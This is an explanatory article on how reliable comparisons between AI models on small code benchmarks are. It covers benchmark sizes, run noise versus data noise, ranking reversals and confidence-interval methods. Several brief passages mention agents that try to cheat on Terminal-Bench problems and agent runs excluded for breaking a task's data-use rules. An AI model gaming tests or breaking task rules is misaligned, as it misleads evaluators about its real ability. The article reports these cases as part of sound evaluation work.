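# How reliable small code-benchmark comparisons are, and when a reversal is a real difference

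## Code benchmarks, their sizes, and what a reversal is

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to decide which of two models is better at writing, repairing or checking software. In *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two models that flag functions with security flaws, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. On code from the VLC media player, CodeBERT scored 92.3 and GraphCodeBERT 72.7 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flaws a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. CodeBERT caught six of the seven vulnerable functions and GraphCodeBERT caught four, so the whole 20-point lead came from two functions. CodeBERT trailed GraphCodeBERT on the datasets with thousands of vulnerable functions.

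Results like this are common because many code benchmarks are small, or are large but contain very few of the cases that matter. A benchmark's size depends on the task the model has to do.

### Writing, repairing and classifying code

In the simplest design, the model writes one short function. The usual example is HumanEval, a set of 164 problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The best model in that paper solved fewer than four in ten of them at the first attempt. For each problem, the model gets a function's name and a short description in English, such as returning the sum of the odd elements that sit in even positions of a list. A computer then runs the model's function against unit tests, which feed it inputs and check the outputs. There are 7.7 tests per problem on average, and the answer counts only if it passes all of them.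 Chen and colleagues preferred this to comparing the model's text with a reference solution because many different programs do the same job. In their data, wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

Agent benchmarks set larger tasks. An agent is a model that works in steps, reading files, running commands and editing code until it ends the attempt. SWE-bench problems come from real issues (bug reports and feature requests) that developers have resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model's change must pass every test, including hidden tests that check whether it resolves the issue and further tests that check whether it broke anything else. SWE-bench Verified is a screened subset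 of 500 problems.

In Terminal-Bench, an agent works at a command line to complete a whole task, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a system, rather than just repairing code. Version 2.0 had 89 problems, each with a written instruction, an isolated software environment, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The current version has 66. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* combines those 66 with 132 problems about changing real repositories and 124 questions about how existing code behaves, for a total of 322 problems with three attempts at each.

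In a classification benchmark, the model doesn't write code but labels existing code as vulnerable or secure, and the marker compares that label with one that people assigned earlier. Even a large dataset of this kind can contain few vulnerable functions. The one drawn from Pidgin, a messaging program, has 8,641 functions, of which only 29 are vulnerable. Researchers use most of any such dataset for training, so the test split, the part they hold back for scoring, contains fewer still. The recall rates (recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a model flags) in Guo and colleagues' results imply that the test split had only five vulnerable functions for Pidgin, seven for VLC, eight for LibPNG and nine for Asterisk.

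One way to feel the difference in size is to ask how far a single problem moves the score.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Size | Effect of one problem | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixes an issue | 500 | 0.2 points | OpenAI |
| HumanEval | writes a function | 164 | 0.6 points | Chen and colleagues |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | answers a question about code | 124 | 0.8 points | Artificial Analysis |
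| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | completes a job at the command line | 66 | 1.5 points | Artificial Analysis |
| VLC test split | labels a function | 7 vulnerable, among roughly 900 | 14 points of recall | Guo and colleagues |
| Pidgin test split | labels a function | 5 vulnerable, among roughly 1,300 | 20 points of recall | Guo and colleagues |

### Why the sets stay small

Code benchmarks are often small, mostly because good problems need experts, and experts are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) observes that benchmarks of advanced or specialised work often have only tens to hundreds of items per task. It gives the example of a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 problems for that benchmark. Three developers judged each problem independently,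 so it took about 5,100 reviews to select the final 500. More than 100 people contributed to version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, which has 74 problems. Domain experts review every problem, and trial agents try both to solve it and to cheat on it.

Evaluation runs also cost money. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an agent up to eight hours per problem. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists one full evaluation of Claude Sonnet 5 at 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $9,600, or about $145 for each of the 66 problems. Other models cost far less, a few of them only hundreds of dollars in total. But at the same cost per problem, evaluating Claude Sonnet 5 on a set ten times as large would cost nearly $100,000.

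Maintainers also remove problems that no longer distinguish between models. Terminal-Bench drops a problem when the newest models of every family solve it five times out of five. Vulnerability data is scarce because vulnerable code is itself rare. Guo and colleagues give one vulnerable function in 500 as an example of the rate in C code by experienced developers. At that rate, a team would have to label about 50,000 functions to find 100 vulnerable ones.

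Larger benchmarks can have the same problem, because people often split them into subsets. OpenAI's difficulty ratings for SWE-bench Verified list 196 problems as fixes of under 15 minutes and only 45 as fixes of over an hour. A comparison of models on the hard problems, those that take over an hour, therefore uses only 45 problems.

### What a score estimates

A score is a number that sums up a model's results on a benchmark. For writing and repair, it is usually pass@1: the probability that the model solves a problem in one attempt, averaged over the problems. With N problems and a probability p for each,

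pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N.

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so Chen and colleagues estimated them by sampling many answers to each problem. For three of their examples, the Codex model's chances were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On a benchmark of just those three problems, its true pass@1 would be about 36%. With a single attempt at each problem, the model would score 33% about three times in four and zero about one time in twelve, but never 36%.

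So a published score is an estimate, a value calculated from limited data that stands in for a true value that can't be observed. The true value of interest is usually also broader than the benchmark. HumanEval's 164 functions are a sample, and most people want to know how well the model writes functions of that sort in general.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured count and its expected value. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but one series of 100 tosses might give 52 heads and the next 47. The standard error for 100 tosses is five heads.

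A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error. For a sample of this size, it usually extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so 52 heads gives a range from 42% to 62%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is: if many people each tossed the coin 100 times and calculated a range this way, about 95 in 100 of their ranges would contain the true value. Bowyer and colleagues point out that people commonly misread the 95% as the probability that one particular range is right.

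Suppose two people toss fair coins 100 times each, and one gets 52 heads and the other 50. A gap of two heads or more, in either direction, turns up in about 83% of such contests. That figure is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. By convention, researchers start to take a gap seriously when the p-value falls below 5%, which here would need a gap of at least 15 heads. The calculation assumes that the coins are equal, so a p-value of 0.83 does not mean they are 83% likely to be equal.

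In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers two models that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and concludes that the second is not reliably better, even if each model would always repeat its answers exactly. On HumanEval, a model that solves half the problems has a standard error of about four points. Treating the results as coin flips is slightly pessimistic, because two models normally face the same problems, and comparing them problem by problem can often detect smaller gaps.

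### Three explanations of a reversal

A reversal occurs when the model that scores higher on one dataset scores lower than the other model on another dataset. The term describes only the observed scores, so a reversal does not by itself show that either model is truly better on any dataset.

Snorkel AI's page has a current example of a reversal among the strongest models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 64.8% to 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and by 39.3% to 36.8% on Senior SWE-bench, a set of harder software engineering problems. But Astra leads by 68.1% to 63.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which takes its problems from researchers' own work. The first release of Terminal-Bench-Science had 70 problems, and on a set of that size Astra's lead amounts to between three and four problems. The reversal could mean that Opus is better at software and Astra at science, or it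 could be due to chance results on a handful of problems.

Chance is the first explanation to consider because it is always present. A model that is slightly better on both kinds of problem may still trail on one set because that set happens to include several problems that suit the other model. Results also vary between runs, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists the sampling of answers, hardware and the surrounding environment among the causes. Chance alone will reverse the order more often when the set is smaller and the models are closer in ability.

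A reversal may also occur because the models really do have different strengths. Artificial Analysis publishes separate scores for each part of its index because coding agents perform differently on questions about code, repairs and terminal work. Unlike CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT also takes in how data flows through a program, which could plausibly help more in some projects than in others. If each model really is better at some kinds of work, which statisticians call a crossover, the reversal is useful because the right choice of model depends on the work.

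Finally, a reversal can come from a fault in the measurement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public problems, are broken. Some of their tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless it happens to use that name. Such faults may affect two models unequally, and on a small benchmark a few of them can change which model scores higher. In the VLC test split, one wrong label among the seven vulnerable functions could shift a model's recall by 14 percentage points.

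The three explanations for a reversal lead to different results when the comparison is repeated. A reversal produced by chance should tend to shrink or vanish on fresh problems of the same kind, while one that reflects a real difference in strengths should persist. If a faulty test produced the reversal, the same model will keep its advantage on every rerun until someone repairs the test.

A reversal can have several causes at once. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 34.4% to 33.8%, a gap of less than half a problem. On version 4.0, Fable 5 leads by 44.5% to 37.3%. Between the two versions, the maintainers removed eight problems, fixed 19 and set a flat eight-hour limit, so the models had to be run again. Any of the three explanations could account for the new order, and the published totals are not enough to distinguish between them.

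## Two sources of chance: which problems were drawn and which run was made

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified with the same settings. The best run solved 132 problems (26.4%) and the worst solved 107 (21.4%). The average across the ten runs was 23.9%.

### Three claims behind one score

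A researcher who had made only the best of those runs could make three claims from it. The safest is that the model solved 26.4% of these 500 problems in that run, which chance can't make wrong because it only records what happened. A riskier claim is that the model solves 26.4% of these problems on average, and the other nine runs suggest that this is about 2.5 points too high. The hardest claim to support is that the model can fix about a quarter of all issues like these, including the many outside the benchmark. Most readers probably interpret a published score this way.

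In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two kinds of accuracy that go beyond a single run's score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute that published their work, says the two may differ meaningfully and that common ways of reporting results fail to distinguish them.

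Run noise is the variation in a score when someone runs the same system again on the same problems, or retrains it from scratch. Data noise is the variation that comes from which problems of a given kind the benchmark happens to include. A claim about the average on these 500 problems needs to allow only for run noise, but a claim about issues of this kind in general needs to allow for both.

### How the two kinds of noise add up

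Noise is easiest to add up as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The standard error of a score is the square root of the score's variance. Suppose someone draws a problem at random and lets the model attempt it once, counting 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Write p for the model's chance of passing that problem. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, then splits the variance of the outcome into two parts:

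total variance = variance of p across problems + average of p(1 − p)

The variance of p across problems is the data noise, and it is large when the model usually passes some problems and almost never passes others. The average of p(1 − p) is the run noise. For one problem, p(1 − p) is zero if the model always passes or always fails, and peaks at 1/4 when the model passes half the time. The variance of the whole score is the sum of the data noise and the run noise, divided by the number of problems, N.

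Suppose a model averages 50% on each of two benchmarks. On the first, p is one half for every problem, so all the variance is run noise. On the second, the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Rerunning it on the second benchmark gives the same score every time, but a new draw of problems might contain 45% or 55% that it can solve. Total variance is 1/4 per problem in both cases, and a single run isn't enough to tell the two benchmarks apart.

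Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case between these extremes, in which the model's chance p of solving a problem is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems. The average of p is 1/2 and the average of p² is 1/3. The data variance is therefore 1/3 − (1/2)² = 1/12, and the run variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The total is again 1/4, but two thirds of it is run variance.

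Run noise shrinks if the model attempts each problem several times and the evaluator averages the results. With K attempts per problem, the run variance falls to 1/(6K), while the data variance stays at 1/12. Two attempts cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half and six by five ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. On a benchmark of HumanEval's size, 164 problems, Miller's example gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

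| Attempts per problem | Error in the average on these 164 problems | Error in the average on problems of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| unlimited | 0 | 2.3 |

More attempts let an evaluator estimate the model's average on these 164 problems as precisely as the budget allows. But the error in estimating its average on problems of this kind in general will not fall below 2.3 points unless the evaluator adds more problems.

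The usual standard error for a single run, the square root of score × (1 − score) / N, already includes both kinds of noise, so evaluators don't need to add the run-to-run spread. A single run can't show how much of the noise comes from each source, because estimating that requires at least two attempts per problem.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, show how to separate run variance from data variance. Say a model passes three of five attempts at a problem. The plain estimate of p(1 − p) is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which tends to be a little low because it measures the five attempts against their own average. Multiplying by 5/4 corrects this, giving 0.30. The run variance is the average of these corrected figures over all problems. To get the data variance, they take the variance of the observed pass rates and subtract a fifth of the run variance, since five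 attempts still leave some run noise in every pass rate. When Wang tested estimates from five answers per question on a set of mathematics problems, leaving out the correction produced errors of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

Counting every run on every problem as a separate trial is a common shortcut that produces intervals of the wrong width. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent exercises from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. For claims about new problems, an interval that treated a model's 5 × 99 = 495 results as separate trials was typically about half as wide as it should have been, because five attempts at one problem carry much less information than attempts at five problems. For claims about those same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as it should have been, because it counted fixed differences in difficulty between problems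 as if they changed from run to run.

### Whether the choice of problems should count

Some evaluators report only run noise, which amounts to treating the benchmark's problems as the only ones of interest. The argument against this has four steps:

1. People use a benchmark score to judge how a model will do on problems outside the benchmark.
2. The benchmark contains only some of the problems that could have served equally well.
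3. A model's chance of success varies from problem to problem.
4. So another, equally good set of problems would have given a different score, and rerunning the model on the present set can't show how different.

If all four hold, an error bar that leaves out data noise is too short for the claim people actually make. The variation in difficulty is easy to confirm. In the LeetCode experiment, models on average either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. People dispute whether the benchmark is a fair draw from some larger pool, and whether that pool matters.

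Benchmarks are not random samples, although Miller's framework assumes that their questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent free problems on the site at the time, so they had every free problem from one period rather than a random sample from many periods. They call the assumption of a wider population an idealisation and report their results with and without it. SWE-bench draws on only 12 projects, and issues from the same project probably resemble each other more than issues from different projects do.

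This objection is factually correct, but it does little to justify shorter error bars. If the makers' choices favour some kinds of problem, the score may be wrong for other kinds in a way that no standard formula captures, so the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated one. Similarity between problems usually has the same effect. Miller measured it on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. However, a benchmark whose makers deliberately balanced easy and hard problems could vary less from one edition to the next than the formula implies. An evaluator would have to show that the makers had done this before relying on it.

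A better objection is that the fixed list is sometimes all that matters. Wang's example is a driving theory test with a published list of questions. A learner who can answer every question on the list will pass, and their performance on other questions is irrelevant. Similarly, a company that will only ever need to convert 60 particular scripts to a new language can ignore data noise. If it has already run both models and will keep the better set of conversions, it can ignore run noise as well. Very few users of public benchmarks are in this position, though, because they rarely need solutions to the benchmark problems themselves.

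*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) takes the fixed-list view and acknowledges its limits. It presents a method and software package of the same name for evaluating coding models through repeated runs. The demonstration compares Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite with a small open model, qwen2.5-coder:7b, on HumanEval. Each complete pass through the 164 problems counts as one observation, and runs continue until the 95% interval for a model's average is no more than one point wide. That took 30 runs for Gemini and 67 for Qwen. Gemini averaged 93.4% and Qwen 82.4%, and Gemini's worst run beat Qwen's best. The interval for the difference is 10.3 to 11.6 points.

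That is a very precise result about these 164 problems. Ortin says that the intervals for the two averages describe repeated runs of this fixed set, and the interval for the difference is based on the same runs. The published averages and spreads allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty in a broader claim about problems of this kind. Subtracting run noise from the total leaves data noise of about 1.6 points for Gemini and 2.2 for Qwen. If those two errors were unrelated, the broader interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 16 points, about eight times as wide as the published one. Comparing the models problem by problem would probably narrow it. Gemini still comes out ahead because the gap is so large. But if the true gap on these problems were only two points, the same 97 runs would still have shown a clear winner, and a fresh set of 164 problems could easily have put the other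 model ahead.

Some evaluators say which source of noise they measured. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on building and extending 32 web applications, running the closed models three times each. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.694 and Kimi K3, which ran only once, scored 0.684. The researchers decline to rank the two, and point out that the spread they measured comes from repeated runs and does not account for the choice of the 32 applications.

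One success can be convincing evidence if the problem is hard enough, such as a famous open problem. Wang accepts this, and explains that such a success is very informative because the chance of success beforehand was close to zero. For the same reason, almost every such test will end in failure and provide no information. Once a benchmark contains problems that several models solve some of the time, successes are less surprising and ordinary statistics apply. Wang makes this point about small agent benchmarks in particular, where a model can pass a problem in one run and fail it in the next, even if the answer is impossible to guess.

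### How far scores move between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues have probably made the most thorough measurement of run noise for coding agents. They tested three open models, each with two scaffolds and at two temperature settings. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and passes messages back and forth. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely one. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

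The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a single run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two single runs of the same system will differ by more than four points about one time in twenty. An improvement of two or three points from one run of each system is therefore weak evidence, even for a claim restricted to these 500 problems.

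Setting the temperature to zero didn't shrink the spread for any of the six combinations, and for four of them the spread grew. Qwen3-32B with one of the scaffolds still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to small rounding differences in the hardware and to the way servers group requests together, both of which can tip a close choice between two tokens. Since an agent reads everything it has written so far before it writes more, one changed token can alter all that follows. In two zero-temperature runs on the same problem from Django, a Python web framework, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run wrote that it would search for a class, went straight to one file and put its new code in the wrong place. The other wrote that it would check the source code, searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

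Lowering the temperature can also change what an evaluator is measuring. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, one of the models, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller had warned against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. This removes the run noise but triples the data variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. An evaluator could have averaged out the run noise over repeated runs, but reducing the added data variance requires more questions.

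Variation between runs can reverse a ranking by itself. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports repeated runs of several models on the same eight programming contests, scored with Elo, the rating system used in chess. MiniMax-M2's average fell from 1,832 in its first run to 1,483 in its third, while DeepSeek v3.1's rose from 1,365 to 1,580. MiniMax therefore led by 467 points in the first run and trailed by 97 in the third. One model's stability is weak evidence of another's, since Kimi K2 stayed within 30 points across its three runs.

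Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, repeated a single task many times instead of testing hundreds of tasks. An agent is given a working program that predicts which flights will leave late and tries to improve it. The score is the chance that the resulting program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. They combined three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. With ten runs excluded for breaking the task's rules on using data, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings.

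Many evaluators average three runs, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka worked out how often that would mislead. They took two pairings that used the same model and compared every possible set of three runs from each. The pairing with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pairings, while picking the winner at random would be wrong 50% of the time.

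Single runs can often rank two models in the wrong order even when their averages really differ. In a further experiment, replacing the smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091. With about 150 runs on each side, that difference is seven standard errors from zero, far too large for run noise to explain. Even so, someone who ran each model once would have found the smaller one ahead 28% of the time.

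These numbers come from one task and may not carry over to others. Even within this task, a precise result on one set of data did not guarantee the same result on another. The hidden flights came from 2006, the same year as the data that the agents used to tune their programs. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the same programs and scored them on a million flights from 2007, the larger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027. That drop is too large to be ordinary data noise, which is tiny with a million flights. The 2007 flights were somewhat different in kind. Anyone who claims that a result holds for "problems of this kind" needs to specify which problems that includes.

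Run noise in classifiers comes from training, which starts from random values and takes the examples in a random order. Once trained, a vulnerability detector of the older type normally gives the same function the same label every time. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, trained nine detectors three times each on the same data, changing only the seed. On average, 34.9% of the functions in the test set did not get the same label from all three versions of a detector.

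The overall scores moved much less, because many of the changes cancelled out. The standard deviation of F1 averaged 2.9 points across detectors, ranging from 0.8 to 7.3. One detector, ReVeal, changed its label on half of the test functions while its F1 had a standard deviation of only 2.7. Changes cancel out like this only when there are many functions, and the dataset here, Devign, has more than 27,000, about half of them vulnerable. In a test split with seven vulnerable functions, very little cancels out. For CodeBERT, 31% of labels depended on the seed. If the same share held for the seven vulnerable functions from VLC, the seed would decide the labels of about two of them, and CodeBERT led GraphCodeBERT there by only two functions.

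Whether retraining noise matters depends on the claim. A team choosing between two finished detectors will install those exact versions, so it can ignore other seeds and focus mainly on data noise. A researcher who claims that one design is better than another is comparing all the detectors each design could produce, and so needs several trained versions of each design.

### Which source is larger

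Data noise can be much larger than the noise between runs for a single model's score. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much unlimited repetition would shrink the error bars on their 99 LeetCode problems when the claim is about problems of this kind in general. The error bars would shrink by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that varied most between runs. The same calculation gives 42% in Miller's example.

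The reason is that only about one in five of the LeetCode problems gave mixed results over five runs. Agents working on real repositories seem to be less consistent. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold solved 52.9% of problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so about 37% gave mixed results. Its run-to-run standard deviation was 1.5 points, and the total standard error for a score of 34.4% on 500 problems is 2.1 points. That leaves about 1.5 points for data noise, so the two sources are roughly equal, and unlimited repetition would shrink the error bars by nearly 30%. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, lower than many evaluations use, and they stress that their figures apply only to that setting and benchmark.

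In the difference between two models' scores, however, run noise is usually larger than data noise. Wang found this by measuring both for many pairs of models across many benchmarks. On MATH500, where each model answered each of 500 math problems about 1,000 times, the standard error from run noise was about twice that from data noise. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about six times as large for two versions of a model that had started from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of training).

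This is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found, because a comparison removes much of the data noise. If a benchmark happens to contain unusually hard problems, both models score lower and the gap between them may hardly change. Run noise doesn't cancel like this, since one model's luck has nothing to do with the other's. Suppose that two models have the same data variance D and the same run variance R, and that r is the correlation between their chances of success, which is 1 if they find exactly the same problems hard and 0 if their difficulties are unrelated. The variance of the difference on one problem is then

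2D(1 − r) + 2R

The first term is data noise and the second is run noise. Run noise is larger whenever 1 − r is smaller than R/D. In Miller's example R/D is 2, so run noise is larger for any two models whose difficulties are at all similar. For the median model in the LeetCode experiment R/D was 0.34, so run noise would be larger only for pairs with a correlation above about 0.66. Models trained on similar data with similar methods may well be that correlated, which Wang suggests is the reason for the general pattern.

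If run noise dominates, repeated attempts are an easy way to get a clearer answer. Wang gives the example of two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per problem on SWE-bench Verified, the better version led by 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. Averaging over five successive checkpoints from each run raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors on the same 500 problems.

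The pattern has exceptions, most of them in cases where the models' answers vary little. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, run noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This fits Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can turn run noise into data noise. Wang also found higher data noise for some Llama models whose answers repeated more than expected, probably because of faulty settings. Finished classifiers are the extreme case because they have no run noise to average away, so checking a reversal between two of them requires more labelled functions.

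## Confidence intervals for a score on few problems

A model that passes 140 of HumanEval's 164 problems in one run scores 85.4%. If the claim is about problems of this kind in general, the confidence interval around that score has to allow for both data noise and run noise. Different methods of calculating the interval agree closely for a score like this, but less closely for scores near 0% or 100% or on very small benchmarks.

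### The ordinary interval

Call the true pass rate p, the observed score p̂ and the number of problems n. The usual interval comes from four steps:

1. If the problems are independent draws, each result is a pass with probability p. The problems don't have to be equally hard, because p is the chance of a pass before anyone knows which problem will come up.
2. One such result has variance p(1 − p), so the average of n results has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).
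3. Averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, the normal distribution (this is the central limit theorem). About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the score should land that close to p about 95% of the time.
4. Nobody knows p, so the observed score p̂ takes its place in the standard error.

The result is the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

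For 140 of 164 the standard error is 2.8 points and the interval runs from 80.0% to 90.8%.

For a model that passes 161 of 164 problems, the same formula gives an interval of 96.1% to 100.2%, whose upper limit is impossible. For a perfect score, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. Taken literally, this would mean that 164 passes prove the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in real results from a 20-question tool-use test and a 15-problem mathematics competition.

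An evaluator can cut the interval off at 100%, but the error at the lower end matters more. If a model's true pass rate is 98%, it will fail one or none of 164 problems about 16% of the time. The Wald interval starts at 98.2% with one failure and is just the single point 100% with none, so it misses the true rate in both cases. Overall, the "95%" interval contains a true rate of 98% only about 84% of the time, compared with about 95% of the time for a true rate of 85%.

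Coverage is also erratic. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated it exactly for many combinations of p and n. With 100 problems, the Wald interval covers a true rate of 89.4% in 95.2% of repetitions, but a true rate of 89.3% in only 91.1%. Coverage jumps like this because the number of passes is always a whole number. A model that passes 94 of 100 problems gets an interval that starts at 89.35%, which includes 89.4% but not 89.3%. About 4% of repetitions end in exactly 94 passes, which accounts for the difference in coverage.

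The Wald interval's coverage doesn't improve steadily as problems are added. At a true pass rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 problems and 91.9% with 40. Many textbooks allow the interval when the expected numbers of passes and failures are both at least five. Brown and colleagues proved that coverage can still drop to 87.5% under this rule, however many problems there are.

### Three better intervals

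The Wilson interval avoids the fourth step. It keeps the unknown p in the standard error and includes every value of p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, they are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This interval is centred on the score the model would have had with about four extra problems, half of them passed. For a score of 140 out of 164 problems, it runs from 79.1% to 90.0%. Its length is within a tenth of a point of the Wald interval's, but it sits about 0.8 points lower.

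The Clopper–Pearson interval doesn't use the normal distribution at all. Its lower end is the pass rate at which a model would have just a 2.5% chance of doing this well or better. Its upper end is the rate at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of doing this badly or worse. Write x for the number of passes, and B(q; a, b) for the point below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies. (The Beta distribution is a standard family of curves over the range from 0 to 1, and most statistics software includes it.) Then

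lower end = B(0.025; x, n − x + 1)
upper end = B(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

The interval is guaranteed to have at least 95% coverage for every p and n, but it is usually a little wider than necessary.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each pass rate was before the test. If all rates from 0% to 100% were equally plausible, then after x passes in n problems their plausibility follows a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution, called the posterior. The interval is the middle 95% of it:

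B(0.025; x + 1, n − x + 1) to B(0.975; x + 1, n − x + 1)

Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range, which is how people often misread the other intervals. Under this prior, a leading model is as likely to pass 5% of HumanEval as 95%, which few people would believe. But the prior has only as much weight as two extra problems, one passed and one failed, so it hardly affects the interval on 164 problems.

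| Method | 140 of 164 | 161 of 164 | 164 of 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 80.0–90.8% | 96.1–100.2% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 79.1–90.0% | 94.8–99.4% | 97.7–100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 79.0–90.4% | 94.7–99.6% | 97.8–100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 79.1–89.9% | 94.8–99.3% | 97.8–99.98% |

Two common variants are the Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull intervals. The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval whose prior counts as half a pass and half a failure. The Agresti–Coull interval adds two passes and two failures to the results and then applies the Wald formula, so it is easy to work out by hand. It gives 94.5% to 99.6% for 161 passes out of 164 problems, but for a perfect score its upper limit slightly exceeds 100%.

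### Whether the choice matters

Miller recommends the normal approximation for any evaluation with "a large number of questions", and applies it to HumanEval's 164 questions in a worked example. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. To bootstrap a score, an evaluator draws n results at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the recalculated scores as the interval. Miller argues from theory and does not test coverage on small benchmarks.

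Bowyer and colleagues ran that test with 100 true pass rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 problems). The 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 problems, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time, because the bootstrap only resamples existing results, so after a perfect score every resampled score is also perfect. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size.

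The simulation's 92.5% coverage figure is an average over all possible pass rates, a fifth of which are below 10% or above 90%, where the Wald interval is at its worst. For a model with a true pass rate of 50%, the Wald interval's coverage with 100 problems is 94.3%. The simulation also favours the Bayesian interval, because the researchers drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees that its average coverage is right. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small benchmarks, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of problems grew.

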